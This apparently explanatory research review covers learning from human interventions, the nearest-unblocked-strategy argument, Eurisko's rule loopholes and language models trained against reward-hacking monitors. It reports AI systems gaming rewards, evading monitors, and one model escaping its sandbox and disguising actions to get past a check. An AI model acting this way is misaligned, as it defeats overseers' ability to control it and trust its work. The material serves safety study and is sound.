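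An example in the appendix of *RLIF* shows that the limit is tight, meaning that some policy really can lose that much. The robot makes the same choice over and over, between an action that earns 1 point and an action that earns nothing. A policy is just the probability of choosing the first. If the better of the expert's policies chooses it with probability $x_1$, the robot avoids excess interventions as long as its own probability is at least $x_1 - \delta$. (The appendix prints $x_1 + \delta$ at this step, but its result needs the minus sign.) The lowest permitted probability gives a loss of

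$$\frac{1 - x_1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is exactly the theorem's limit when $\varepsilon = 1$. With a perfect expert and the same numbers as before, the robot chooses the good action 95% of the time and earns 95 points out of 100.

However, the robot has no incentive to choose the good action only 95% of the time. Any probability from 95% to 100% leads to the same rate of interventions, so a robot that always chooses the good action earns just as much reward. The example proves that the loss can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

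### Why a looser threshold leaves more policies

Pronovost and colleagues use geometry to describe what is left open. Suppose again that the vehicle can only drive at 20, 29 or 31 km/h. Any policy is three fractions that add up to one, such as 50% of the time at 20, 30% at 29 and 20% at 31. The possible policies form a triangle with a corner for each speed. The intervention rate is the fraction of time spent at 31, so it falls steadily as the policy moves from the 31 km/h corner toward the opposite side. It is zero along that side, which contains every mixture of 20 and 29.

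With many states, the fractions become an occupancy $d$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. The set of possible occupancies is a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. The intervention rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}[\phi(s,a)],$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the chance of an intervention after action $a$ in state $s$. This is a linear function of $d$, and a linear function on a polytope always takes its lowest values on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Training a robot to avoid interventions confines it to that face. If the vehicle's overseer lowers the threshold to 25 km/h, the face shrinks to the corner at 20. If the overseer raises it to 35, the face is the whole triangle.

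A policy that avoids interventions must exclude some actions that draw no intervention themselves but lead to one later. Suppose the overseer intervenes when a vehicle passes 30 km/h. If accelerating hard at 28 km/h means the vehicle can't help passing 30, the policy must not accelerate hard there. A robot that looks ahead will therefore keep some distance from the threshold wherever it might otherwise be carried across.

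In most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues use a simulated overseer who stops the robot whenever

$$Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B.$$

$\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, so $B$ is the loss of value that the overseer will accept in one action. The experiments in Lunar Lander, a moon-landing task, use $B$ values of 1, 3 and 5. These are small compared with the 200 points an attempt needs to count as a success, but if the craft lost 5 points at every step, the losses would add up to 500 at a discount factor of 0.99. Even with $B = 1$, they could reach 100.

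Pronovost and colleagues plot the scores at each threshold but don't give exact figures. RLIF did well when the threshold was strict and got worse as $B$ rose. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, it produced a robot that bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

Their theory explains this. When RLIF's bonus for random behaviour is very small, the method is equivalent to restricting the robot to the face and then training it with zero reward and the same bonus. If most policies on the face are useless for the task, the resulting policy probably will be too.

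### Staying close to an earlier policy

The alternative that Pronovost and colleagues propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, usually one that learned by copying demonstrations. RIFT maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\right].$$

The first term in the sum penalizes interventions. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and the weight $\omega$ sets how much that difference counts.

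Suppose the vehicle's prior policy drives at 20 km/h 50% of the time, at 29 km/h 20% of the time and at 31 km/h 30% of the time. With $\omega = 1$, RIFT cuts the time at 31 km/h to about 14%. With $\omega = 0.1$ or less, RIFT cuts it to almost zero and keeps the ratio between the other two speeds the same, so the vehicle drives at 20 km/h 71% of the time and at 29 km/h 29% of the time. Under RLIF, the vehicle would divide its time equally between those two speeds.

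Pronovost and colleagues prove that a penalty centred on the prior in this way never increases interventions, and reduces them unless the prior already has as few as possible. They have no such guarantee for RLIF, because a large enough bonus for random behaviour can raise the intervention rate. RIFT's guarantee covers only interventions, so whether the robot gets better at the task depends on the prior.

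The craft trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Under the same overseer, the craft trained with RIFT also avoided interventions, but it landed, because its prior already contained some knowledge of how to land. When the overseer objected only to the craft's horizontal behaviour, RIFT's failures were crashes, which the overseer's rule didn't cover.

RIFT also worked much better than RLIF when overseers were unreliable. In one set of tests with immediate interventions, RLIF succeeded 62% of the time and RIFT 99%. When interventions came 32 steps late, RLIF fell to 1% and RIFT stayed at 99%. When the overseer missed 99% of violations, RLIF succeeded 20% of the time and RIFT 95%. But RIFT's advantage nearly disappeared when false alarms interrupted about 99% of otherwise successful attempts, with RIFT succeeding 61% of the time and RLIF 59%.

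Surprisingly, RIFT could learn new behaviour despite the prior. In another test, the overseer stopped descents that even the optimal policy used. RIFT's craft learned to come down more slowly than either the optimal policy or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing.

In a counterexample from the same paper, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, so it contained no information that the interventions didn't already provide. The prior succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate. A prior that chooses completely at random is just as unhelpful, because RIFT then becomes RLIF.

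They also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies works for every task. If the interventions leave at least two different occupancies, then for any occupancy the rule picks, there is a task for which another is better. A prior can also lead the robot towards the threshold. If the prior came from impatient drivers who spent 20% of their time at 20 km/h, 60% at 29 and 20% at 31, RIFT with a small $\omega$ would have the vehicle drive at 29 km/h three-quarters of the time.

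Pronovost and colleagues found that a policy can learn to avoid stops even without an intervention penalty. When they treated a stop as the end of all reward, the policy's success rate collapsed, because it avoided stops to keep earning reward for resembling the prior. They therefore treat a stop as a break in the data and still count the estimated value of the interrupted state.

### What people react to

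These simulated overseers judge one action at a time. *Q-OIL* compares that assumption with the logs of its eight human supervisors, which cover 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. A separately trained value function scored each moment. The value of the robot's action, compared with the best action available, was almost the same whether or not the person took over. What differed was the robot's recent progress, measured as the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

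$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

For every participant and every task, the robot made less progress before takeovers than at other times. People stepped in after it had stopped making progress or had started to undo it.

The paper models this as an overseer who is likely to intervene when progress falls below a threshold $\delta$. On held-out data, the model caught 61% of real interventions, and 17.5% of its flags were correct. A model based on the value of the current action caught 45%, with 11% of its flags correct, and random guessing at the human intervention rate scored about 8% on both measures. Progress therefore predicted interventions better than the value of the current action did, but most of the model's flags were still wrong.

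The progress model was a more convincing stand-in for people during training. It produced the same ranking of six learning methods as a trial with four human supervisors.

The result may not carry over to driving. The participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers asked them to watch for this, the finding partly reflects the instructions. The tasks involved moving objects in a simulator, where a single bad action rarely does harm. Someone watching a vehicle near pedestrians has more reason to react to a single bad action.

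A threshold on progress would teach a robot different behavior from a threshold on single actions. In these tasks, the only reward comes from finishing, so the value rises towards 1 as the end gets closer. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $k$ is 10, the robot has to gain at least 0.05 every ten steps. It can do that at most 20 times, so it has to finish within about 200 steps or face an intervention. A craft that hovered to avoid landing would soon trigger an intervention, though it could hover forever if $\delta$ were zero. The robot would still have no reason to finish sooner than the threshold requires.

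But the threshold also allows almost any behaviour that keeps the vehicle moving fast enough. If the overseer takes over whenever the vehicle covers less than 50 metres in 30 seconds, the vehicle learns to average at least 6 km/h. Driving past pedestrians at 60 km/h also meets that threshold, so an overseer who cares about both delay and danger needs a separate threshold for danger.

Interventions based on progress also suit RLIF poorly, because it puts the −1 on the last action before the takeover. After a long stall, that action is probably no worse than the ones before it. If the robot sees only its current state, it can't tell whether it has just arrived there or has been stuck for a minute, though the overseer would treat the two cases differently. This may help explain why RLIF failed to learn under the four human supervisors, who trained each method for 8,000 steps on one task and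 12,000 on another. But a method that used the task reward as well as human corrections also failed, so the training may have been too short for both.

Late interventions cause a similar problem in driving. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained simulated cars whose human overseer could take the wheel. They point out that the car may already be correcting its mistake by the time the human reacts, so a fixed penalty for each takeover would punish the correction. Their penalty depends on how much the car's action differs from the human's at the moment of takeover, so it is close to zero if both are braking. A fixed penalty gave worse results.

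### Did any of the robots work near the threshold?

These studies report scores, success rates and how often the overseer intervened, but none measured how far the trained robots stayed from the threshold. Measuring that distance would have been easy in simulation, where the overseer has to calculate it at every step to decide whether to intervene. The closest measurement is the average distance to obstacles in the Expert Intervention Learning experiments, which isn't the distance to the expert's threshold.

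The results give some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that the robots were not near the threshold. The overseer of RLIF's walker tolerated actions slightly worse than those of an expert that scored about 20. A robot that used all of this tolerance at every step could hardly have walked better than that expert, but the walker scored 102.9. The hovering craft in Lunar Lander is even clearer evidence, because it failed at the task by staying far inside the tolerated region.

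RLIF rewarded the robot only for avoiding interventions, and RIFT added only a reason to resemble the prior, so neither method gave the robot anything to gain from getting closer to the threshold. The results are what we would expect from a robot that is indifferent to how close it gets. Strict thresholds worked because few bad policies could satisfy them, and loose ones often failed because many could. *Q-OIL* introduces a method that includes a task reward, but the robot earns it by finishing the task, which the overseer also wants. None of these experiments recreates the case of the vehicle with a speed bonus, which earns more reward the faster it goes until the overseer steps in.

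Li and colleagues' method comes closer to producing an agent that works just inside the overseer's threshold. It rewards the car for varied behaviour while the human isn't intervening, so that the car explores everything the human permits. This should sometimes take the car near the threshold, but the method doesn't reward the car for staying there.

An agent can also gain from crossing the threshold. In Li and colleagues' method, the car learns to value situations where the human drives, because the method treats the human's actions as better than the car's. Without a penalty for interventions, the car can therefore learn to provoke them, for example by heading off the road when it is near the edge so that the human has to take the wheel. They saw this behaviour when they removed the penalty. To prevent it, they penalize the car at the first step of each takeover.

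## How is this related to the nearest unblocked strategy?

The robots in these experiments had little or nothing to gain from working near the threshold. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents an older AI safety argument about agents that do have something to gain. Suppose an agent's best option is $X$, and its developers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about $X$. The agent's next-best option may be $X'$, a close variant that escapes the penalty.

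For example, suppose the forbidden strategy is worth 100 points to the agent, a variant the developers overlooked is worth 97, and the strategy they intended is worth 60. Each penalty subtracts 100 points.

| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty on the forbidden strategy | Penalty on the variant too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncovered variant | 97 | 97 | −3 |
| Intended | 60 | 60 | 60 |

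The first penalty lowers the agent's score by only three points, because the agent switches to the variant. Here a second penalty is enough to make the intended strategy the best one. But if there were a long series of variants, each worth three points less than the one before, the developers would have to penalize 13 of them to get the same result.

The same applies to the delivery vehicle with the speed bonus, which would otherwise drive at 60 km/h but settles at 30, the closest speed the overseer tolerates.

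Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, points out that the agent was attempting the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too.

### The happiness example

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first it does things everyone likes, such as organizing files, telling jokes and taking out the garbage. The programmers then give it more computing power, and it starts to consider options it couldn't have thought of before. Each time it comes up with a bad plan, the programmers notice before it acts and patch its goal by deducting points for that kind of plan.

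| The AI's plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Penalize the AI for administering heroin |
| Give them cocaine instead | Penalize every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a new drug that isn't on the list | Penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
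| Pay humans to administer it | Extend the penalty to anyone who gives people such drugs against their will, but leave room for psychiatric hospitals |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | Penalize AIs for persuading people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It grows more capable until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of their own opiates, which none of the patches rules out.

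In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI has a goal $U_i$ in round $i$, and its best option is $X_i$. The programmers add a penalty $P_i$ to get a new goal:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

The AI behaves acceptably until its range of options grows. The best option is then $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ just enough to escape the patch $P_i$. A period of acceptable behavior after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch has solved the problem, because the AI may not have found the next variant yet.

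Yudkowsky grants that the story could end well if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, never hid anything and always let the programmers edit its goal. But he wouldn't want to rely on this.

### What the argument assumes

One of the three conditions Arbital lists is that the agent searches for whatever leads to its goal, so it can find another route when one is blocked. A vehicle with an intervention-only reward doesn't meet this condition, so we can't use the argument to predict where the vehicle will settle.

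The domain must also be too rich for the developers to describe every option similar to the forbidden one. For example, they can't check every chemical or trick that has roughly the effect of heroin. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough, because developers who penalize a program for playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them has the same effect.

Finally, the developers must lack an exact way to specify what they value. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its developers don't have to forbid bad moves one by one. But if a poor early program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, forbidding that might just make it throw the queen onto the left edge.

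Yudkowsky expects the last condition to hold for most of what people care about, because simple words can stand for very complicated categories. "Poisonous" is one word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely irregular. "Do $X$, but not a low-value version of $X$" sounds simple for the same reason. An agent that had the whole human concept of "low-value" could follow this instruction without patches. Otherwise, he argues, people are unlikely to supply enough examples to specify the concept.

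He sees the same pattern in human behaviour, though he warns that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. When a law bans a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this in the comments on the page but doubted that it would matter in practice. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build an advanced system to maximize an explicit goal minus a few improvised penalties, because that design looks hopeless for many other reasons. Yudkowsky thought their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich range of options. One alternative was an agent that does what its overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky bet that even this would turn out to be a maximizer once someone worked out the design in detail.

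When an agent learns from interventions, its developers don't use the design Christiano considered hopeless, a written goal with a list of exceptions. But if the agent also has a task reward, training still maximizes that reward minus a penalty, so the nearest unblocked strategy argument still applies.

### When the next-best option isn't a close variant

The next-best option doesn't have to resemble the forbidden one. If the intended strategy in the table were worth 98 points instead of 60, one penalty would be enough. A very different strategy could also be worth 99, and the developers might like it more or less than the variant. A distant option won in the case of the vehicle that earned 25 points at 20 km/h and only 22 at 30 km/h.

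The argument also fails if the developers change the objective. A patch leaves the original goal in place, so the happiness AI still favors anything that produces the same brain states as heroin. Replacing the vehicle's speed bonus with the reward that peaks at 20 km/h would remove its incentive to go faster than that.

A third possibility is that the block covers every strategy similar to the one it targets. The overseer's threshold does this for speed, since it rules out every speed above 30, but it doesn't cover other ways to save time, such as passing closer to pedestrians or taking corners harder. Yudkowsky recommends approving certain strategies and forbidding everything else. The list of approved strategies then doesn't grow when the agent becomes more capable and finds new strategies that nobody has forbidden individually. However, the agent can't use a good strategy until someone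 has approved it.

### Eurisko

A well-known case of patching comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford. It designed the winning fleets in the 1981 and 1982 US championships of a war game in which players buy futuristic ships on a fixed budget. In a popular version of the story, which Lenat's own papers only partly support, the organizers changed the rules to stop Eurisko, but it won again with much the same strategy by sinking its own damaged ships.

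Each fleet had to hold back some of its tonnage as supply ships called fuel tenders. According to Lenat (1983), *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, one of Eurisko's rules of thumb led to the idea of using warships as tenders, so that a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only ever done it in desperation. For 1982, the organizers made the exchange slower. Lenat writes that their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. Both tricks remove a damaged ship from the battle line, so sinking the ship looks like a close variant of exchanging it.

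But the 1982 fleet as a whole was very different from the earlier one. In *EURISKO*, a companion paper from the same year, Lenat reports that the main ships of the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. The new rules had made many of the best designs illegal or useless, and the program's next winning design was far from them. The program kept more general ideas, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs.

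Eurisko also had a lot of human help. Lenat went through its results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleting rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

The game fits Yudkowsky's conditions well. Eurisko was searching for fleets that would win, and the rule changes didn't alter that aim. With about 50 design choices per ship and up to 100 different ships, the organizers couldn't check every design similar to one they had banned. Some of Eurisko's designs only just cleared a threshold in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship.

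The organizers eventually switched from changing the rules to keeping the program out. Lenat withdrew Eurisko, and he told the journalist George Johnson, who wrote *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), that the organizers would have ended the tournament if it had entered and won a third time.

### From prohibitions to judgments

A list of prohibitions covers only what somebody thought of, but an overseer who steps in whenever behaviour looks bad enough can also stop things that nobody foresaw. Suppose the delivery company's only rule is a 30 km/h speed limit, and the vehicle finds that it can save time by driving along the pavement at 25 km/h. The rule doesn't forbid this, but a human overseer would take over immediately. The same overseer would object to the brain-altering plan as readily as to the heroin.

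However, the overseer can only react to what they perceive. Let $V(x)$ be the real value of behaviour $x$ to the overseer, and $\hat V(x)$ the value it appears to have. If the overseer intervenes whenever the apparent value is below some level $\tau$, an agent with task reward $f$ has the problem

$$\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat V(x) \ge \tau.$$

If we write the overseer's error as $e(x) = \hat V(x) - V(x)$, the constraint becomes $V(x) \ge \tau - e(x)$. The agent can therefore choose a behaviour whose true value is below $\tau$ by as much as the overseer overrates it.

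With the same penalties as before (one point for each km/h above 20 and ten for taking over), $\tau = -10$ for the vehicle's overseer. Suppose the overseer judges speed from a video feed, and on wide streets the vehicle looks 8 km/h slower than it is. The vehicle can then drive at 38 km/h there without an intervention. The overseer sees a loss of 10 points, but the real loss is 18. A vehicle with a speed bonus would also learn to prefer routes with wide streets because it earns more reward on them, without needing to understand the camera.

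A threshold on the overseer's judgment therefore blocks unforeseen behaviour that looks bad, but not behaviour that looks better than it is. Eurisko, which scored its own rules of thumb by how useful they seemed, also produced an example of this. Johnson describes a new rule whose score kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule found the most highly rated new concepts and inserted its own name as their creator. The scoring system was general enough to reward any useful rule, but it depended on records that a rule could change.

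OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a much more capable system, an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, while the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit its access, and then posted the results publicly.

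In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing, and the check no longer recognized it. The model said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it used the disguise to get past the check.

The disguised attempt closely fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, because the model kept its aim and changed its method just enough to escape the block. The public posting fits less clearly, because the model had conflicting instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this ability kept the model aligned for longer. So some of what looks like a search for loopholes may have happened because the model forgot its instructions.

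OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its safeguards. Controls on individual actions had missed sequences in which each step looked acceptable. A new monitor reviews the work as a whole and can pause it for the user to inspect, which makes it more like an overseer's judgment than a list of prohibitions. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and they can't show what a model would do after long experience with the new monitor.

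### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong suggests that an agent might avoid this problem by learning what its patches have in common. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after the next patch a red one. A better robot would treat the patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases. Even a single patch requires some of this learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any place and light. Armstrong hopes that with enough varied patches, an agent might infer restrictions that look nothing like them, such as not imprisoning small children.

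He worries that the agent might instead learn to manipulate the human. Every patch followed a human's objection, so "avoid objections" fits the examples as well as "don't break vases" does. A robot that hides the broken pieces follows the first rule but not the second. A preference for simple rules favours "don't break vases" over a long list of colours, but it may also favour "avoid objections" over a full account of what people care about. With an intervention-only reward, "avoid objections" is a correct reading of the reward, since the agent earns it by avoiding interventions.

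Language models can generalize from narrow training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on insecure code made models misbehave on unrelated questions. It also cites a finding that models learn general misbehaviour more efficiently and stably than narrow misbehaviour. If good behaviour generalized the same way, a few patches might also prevent much of the misbehaviour they don't directly target.

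In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), agents learned by imitating either a teacher that did its tasks safely or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but generalizing to new tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated way safe behaviour depends on the task.

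Anthropic's experiments with its own models suggest that training on examples of good behaviour works much better when the examples include ethical reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional scenarios that tempt a model to use blackmail, sabotage or false accusations to reach its goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

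Training on scenarios close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues got equally good test results from a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. The training used demonstrations of good behaviour rather than penalties for bad behaviour, so the comparison with patches is indirect. Still, the result isn't promising for patches, which usually stay close to the behaviour that prompted them and come without reasons, just as an overseer who only takes the controls gives no reasons.

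In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained each model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a different value, then trained all the models on identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the value from its own documents to new subjects, including art and transport. The same examples can therefore lead models to adopt different general rules, depending on what they learned beforehand.

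A correction may also work in some settings but not others. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts on its own. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. In one set of tests, GPT-4.1 was trained on conversations that presented bad security advice as teaching material. It had this problem when another model had written the advice, but not when GPT-4.1 had written it itself.

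This might not hold up if the forbidden behaviour were rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training environments that encourage it.

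## Do language models learn the thresholds of the monitors that train them?

Developers can train a language model against a monitor that scores each output and triggers a penalty when the score exceeds a threshold. The model might learn to keep its scores just below that threshold. The most detailed evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained a small model against many kinds of monitor. The model often learned which bad outputs the monitor would miss. There is much less evidence that models learn to keep their scores just below the threshold when the monitor scores their outputs correctly.

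### From a score to a threshold

Wong and colleagues set their cut-offs by the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent outputs that a monitor flags, and aimed for 5%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which compares how many reward hacks different monitors catch, uses 2%. One of its two coding benchmarks had 187 innocent episodes, so the cut-off there depends on the three or four that scored highest.

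A cut-off chosen on one set of outputs can give very different results on another. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, which monitors a model's activations, on examples of deception from settings other than coding, then tried three cut-offs on coding answers.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Cut-off (scale of 0 to 1) | Innocent answers flagged | Reward hacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.8% | 13% |
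| 5% | 0.48 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 39.7% | 88% |

With the middle cut-off, about half of all reward hacks are in the tolerated region.

### The experiment

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on three tasks, each with a loophole. In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could replace the tests with its own and get all 3.5 points for a wrong answer. In the medical chat task, it earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistaken guess. In the short biography task, the reward counted detail double, so the model could gain by making up facts.

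They ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds and did most of their comparisons on the coding task. A coding run failed if reward hacks outnumbered correct answers at some point in training, or if it degenerated, meaning that the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its rate before training.

Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in reward hacking. Most runs still did when training subtracted 3 points for each answer flagged by the probe or a judge (a larger language model). Training against the judge made the model only slightly better at coding, and training against the probe made it slightly worse.

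### Errors with and without a pattern

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at preventing reward hacking and at preserving what the model learned about coding.

If a monitor's errors are random, the model has no pattern to learn. Suppose each reward hack earns 3.5 points, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks and deducts 3 points for each one it catches. The average hack then earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points. If the misses are random, every kind of hack earns 0.8 on average, so the model can't do better by choosing one kind over another. If the monitor always misses the same 10% of hacks, the average is still 0.8 at first, but those hacks earn 3.5 points every time and the rest earn 0.5. Training reinforces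 the kind that earns 3.5, and once the model produces only that kind, the monitor catches none of its hacks.

The same applies to the delivery vehicle with the speed bonus. If the overseer misses one violation in ten at random, driving at 60 km/h earns $60 - 90 = -30$ points on average, compared with 30 for staying at the threshold. But if all the misses are on wide streets, driving at 60 km/h there earns the full 60 points.

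Whether reward hacking is the better strategy also depends on how many points an honest attempt would earn. By the time hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned an average of $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 = 1.55$ points before any penalties. A monitor that is right 90% of the time wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts, which lowers the average to 1.25. (The paper mentions false alarms only on correct answers, but 1.25 requires them on wrong answers too.) An honest attempt therefore still earns more than the 0.8 points expected from hacking.

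The table applies the same arithmetic to a 70% monitor and to the two real ones, using their error rates before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
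| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe's initial miss rate is therefore enough to explain its poor results. It missed half of all hacks from the start, so hacking earned more than honest work even before the model learned anything about the probe's weaknesses. The judge is stronger evidence that patterns matter. At first, hacking earned about as much as honest work under the judge and much more under the 70% monitor, yet the judge did no better than that monitor. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. If it came to flag only 30% of hacks, the average hack would earn 2.6 points.

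Three other judges not used in training also became 30 to 34% less accurate on the same runs, so what the model learned wasn't specific to the judge used in training.

An average can hide differences between problems, though. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem 16 times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the average for that problem. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt at a problem the model can never solve earns only 0.2 points, so a hack worth 0.8 does better. Hacking earns more on average than honest attempts on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, and 20% was its average success rate before training. This may partly explain why easier problems helped. When the average starting success rate was 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking.

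*Steering RL Training* (2025), a smaller study by the same researchers with three seeds per set-up, had found the opposite about random errors. A probe with 80% accuracy prevented reward hacking completely, while a monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors failed to prevent it in one of three runs. But the researchers had trained the probe on examples of the loophole the model could exploit, and a probe trained on such examples also worked very well in the later study. So errors with a pattern aren't always harmful. A monitor that wrongly flags innocent outputs resembling hacks could help, if it discourages the steps that lead to hacking.

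### Penalty size, strictness and stronger judges

The expected rewards also explain why a small penalty fails. If the probe flags 51% of hacks and 9.6% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed about 4.7 points before honest work has the higher expected reward. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, and the smallest didn't reduce hacking at all. The model hacked and took the occasional penalty, without needing to evade the monitor first.

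Larger penalties and stricter cut-offs both reduced the number of failed runs. Fewer runs failed when the probe controlled more of the reward (correlation −0.65). But the probe also tended to become less reliable as its share of the reward grew, though this correlation was weak (−0.24).

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using the score:

- A proportional penalty grows with the score, so almost every output loses something.
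- A threshold penalty takes the full amount from outputs above the cut-off and nothing from the rest.
- Screening drops flagged outputs from training, so the model learns nothing from them, good or bad.

The proportional penalty gave the model the most information about the monitor, and stronger signals generally prevented more hacking. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty to 6 points, the model stopped trying to solve the problems in 40% of the runs with the proportional penalty and gave answers that received almost no penalty, just as the lunar lander avoided interventions by never landing.

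A proportional penalty can give an empty answer more reward than an honest attempt. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems and the monitor gives honest attempts a score of 0.2. With a proportional penalty of up to 6 points, each honest attempt loses 1.2 points and earns an average of −0.1. An answer that compiles but makes no attempt, with a score of 0.03, loses only 0.18 and earns 0.32. With a threshold penalty and a cut-off of 0.48, neither answer is penalized, so the honest attempt earns an average of 1.1 and the empty one 0.5. Tolerating scores below a cut-off can therefore protect honest work from a monitor's small mistakes, which complicates the case for graded feedback.

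Degeneration happened in 12 of the study's 670 training runs, all on the coding task. Two of the 12 cases came from a change to the task reward, not from avoiding a monitor.

Screening gave the model the least information about the monitor. It prevented the probe from becoming less reliable, but some runs still hacked by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening didn't help with the judge. Dropping outputs can also backfire if the monitor flags too many. In one run of the smaller study, the monitor eventually dropped more than half of all outputs, and the hacks it missed then dominated the outputs the model learned from.

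Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges did better, but the judges' accuracy before training didn't predict this. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy on a fixed set of examples, at 86% and 85%. But GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the model trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a score helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

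Combining the lessons worked well on the medical task, where the improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe required a cut-off that flagged 48% of innocent answers on the validation set to do this. On the biography task, a stronger judge with a stricter cut-off lowered the hacking rate by about 86 percentage points, but the best probe set-up lowered it by only 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in validation but about 30% of those that emerged in training.

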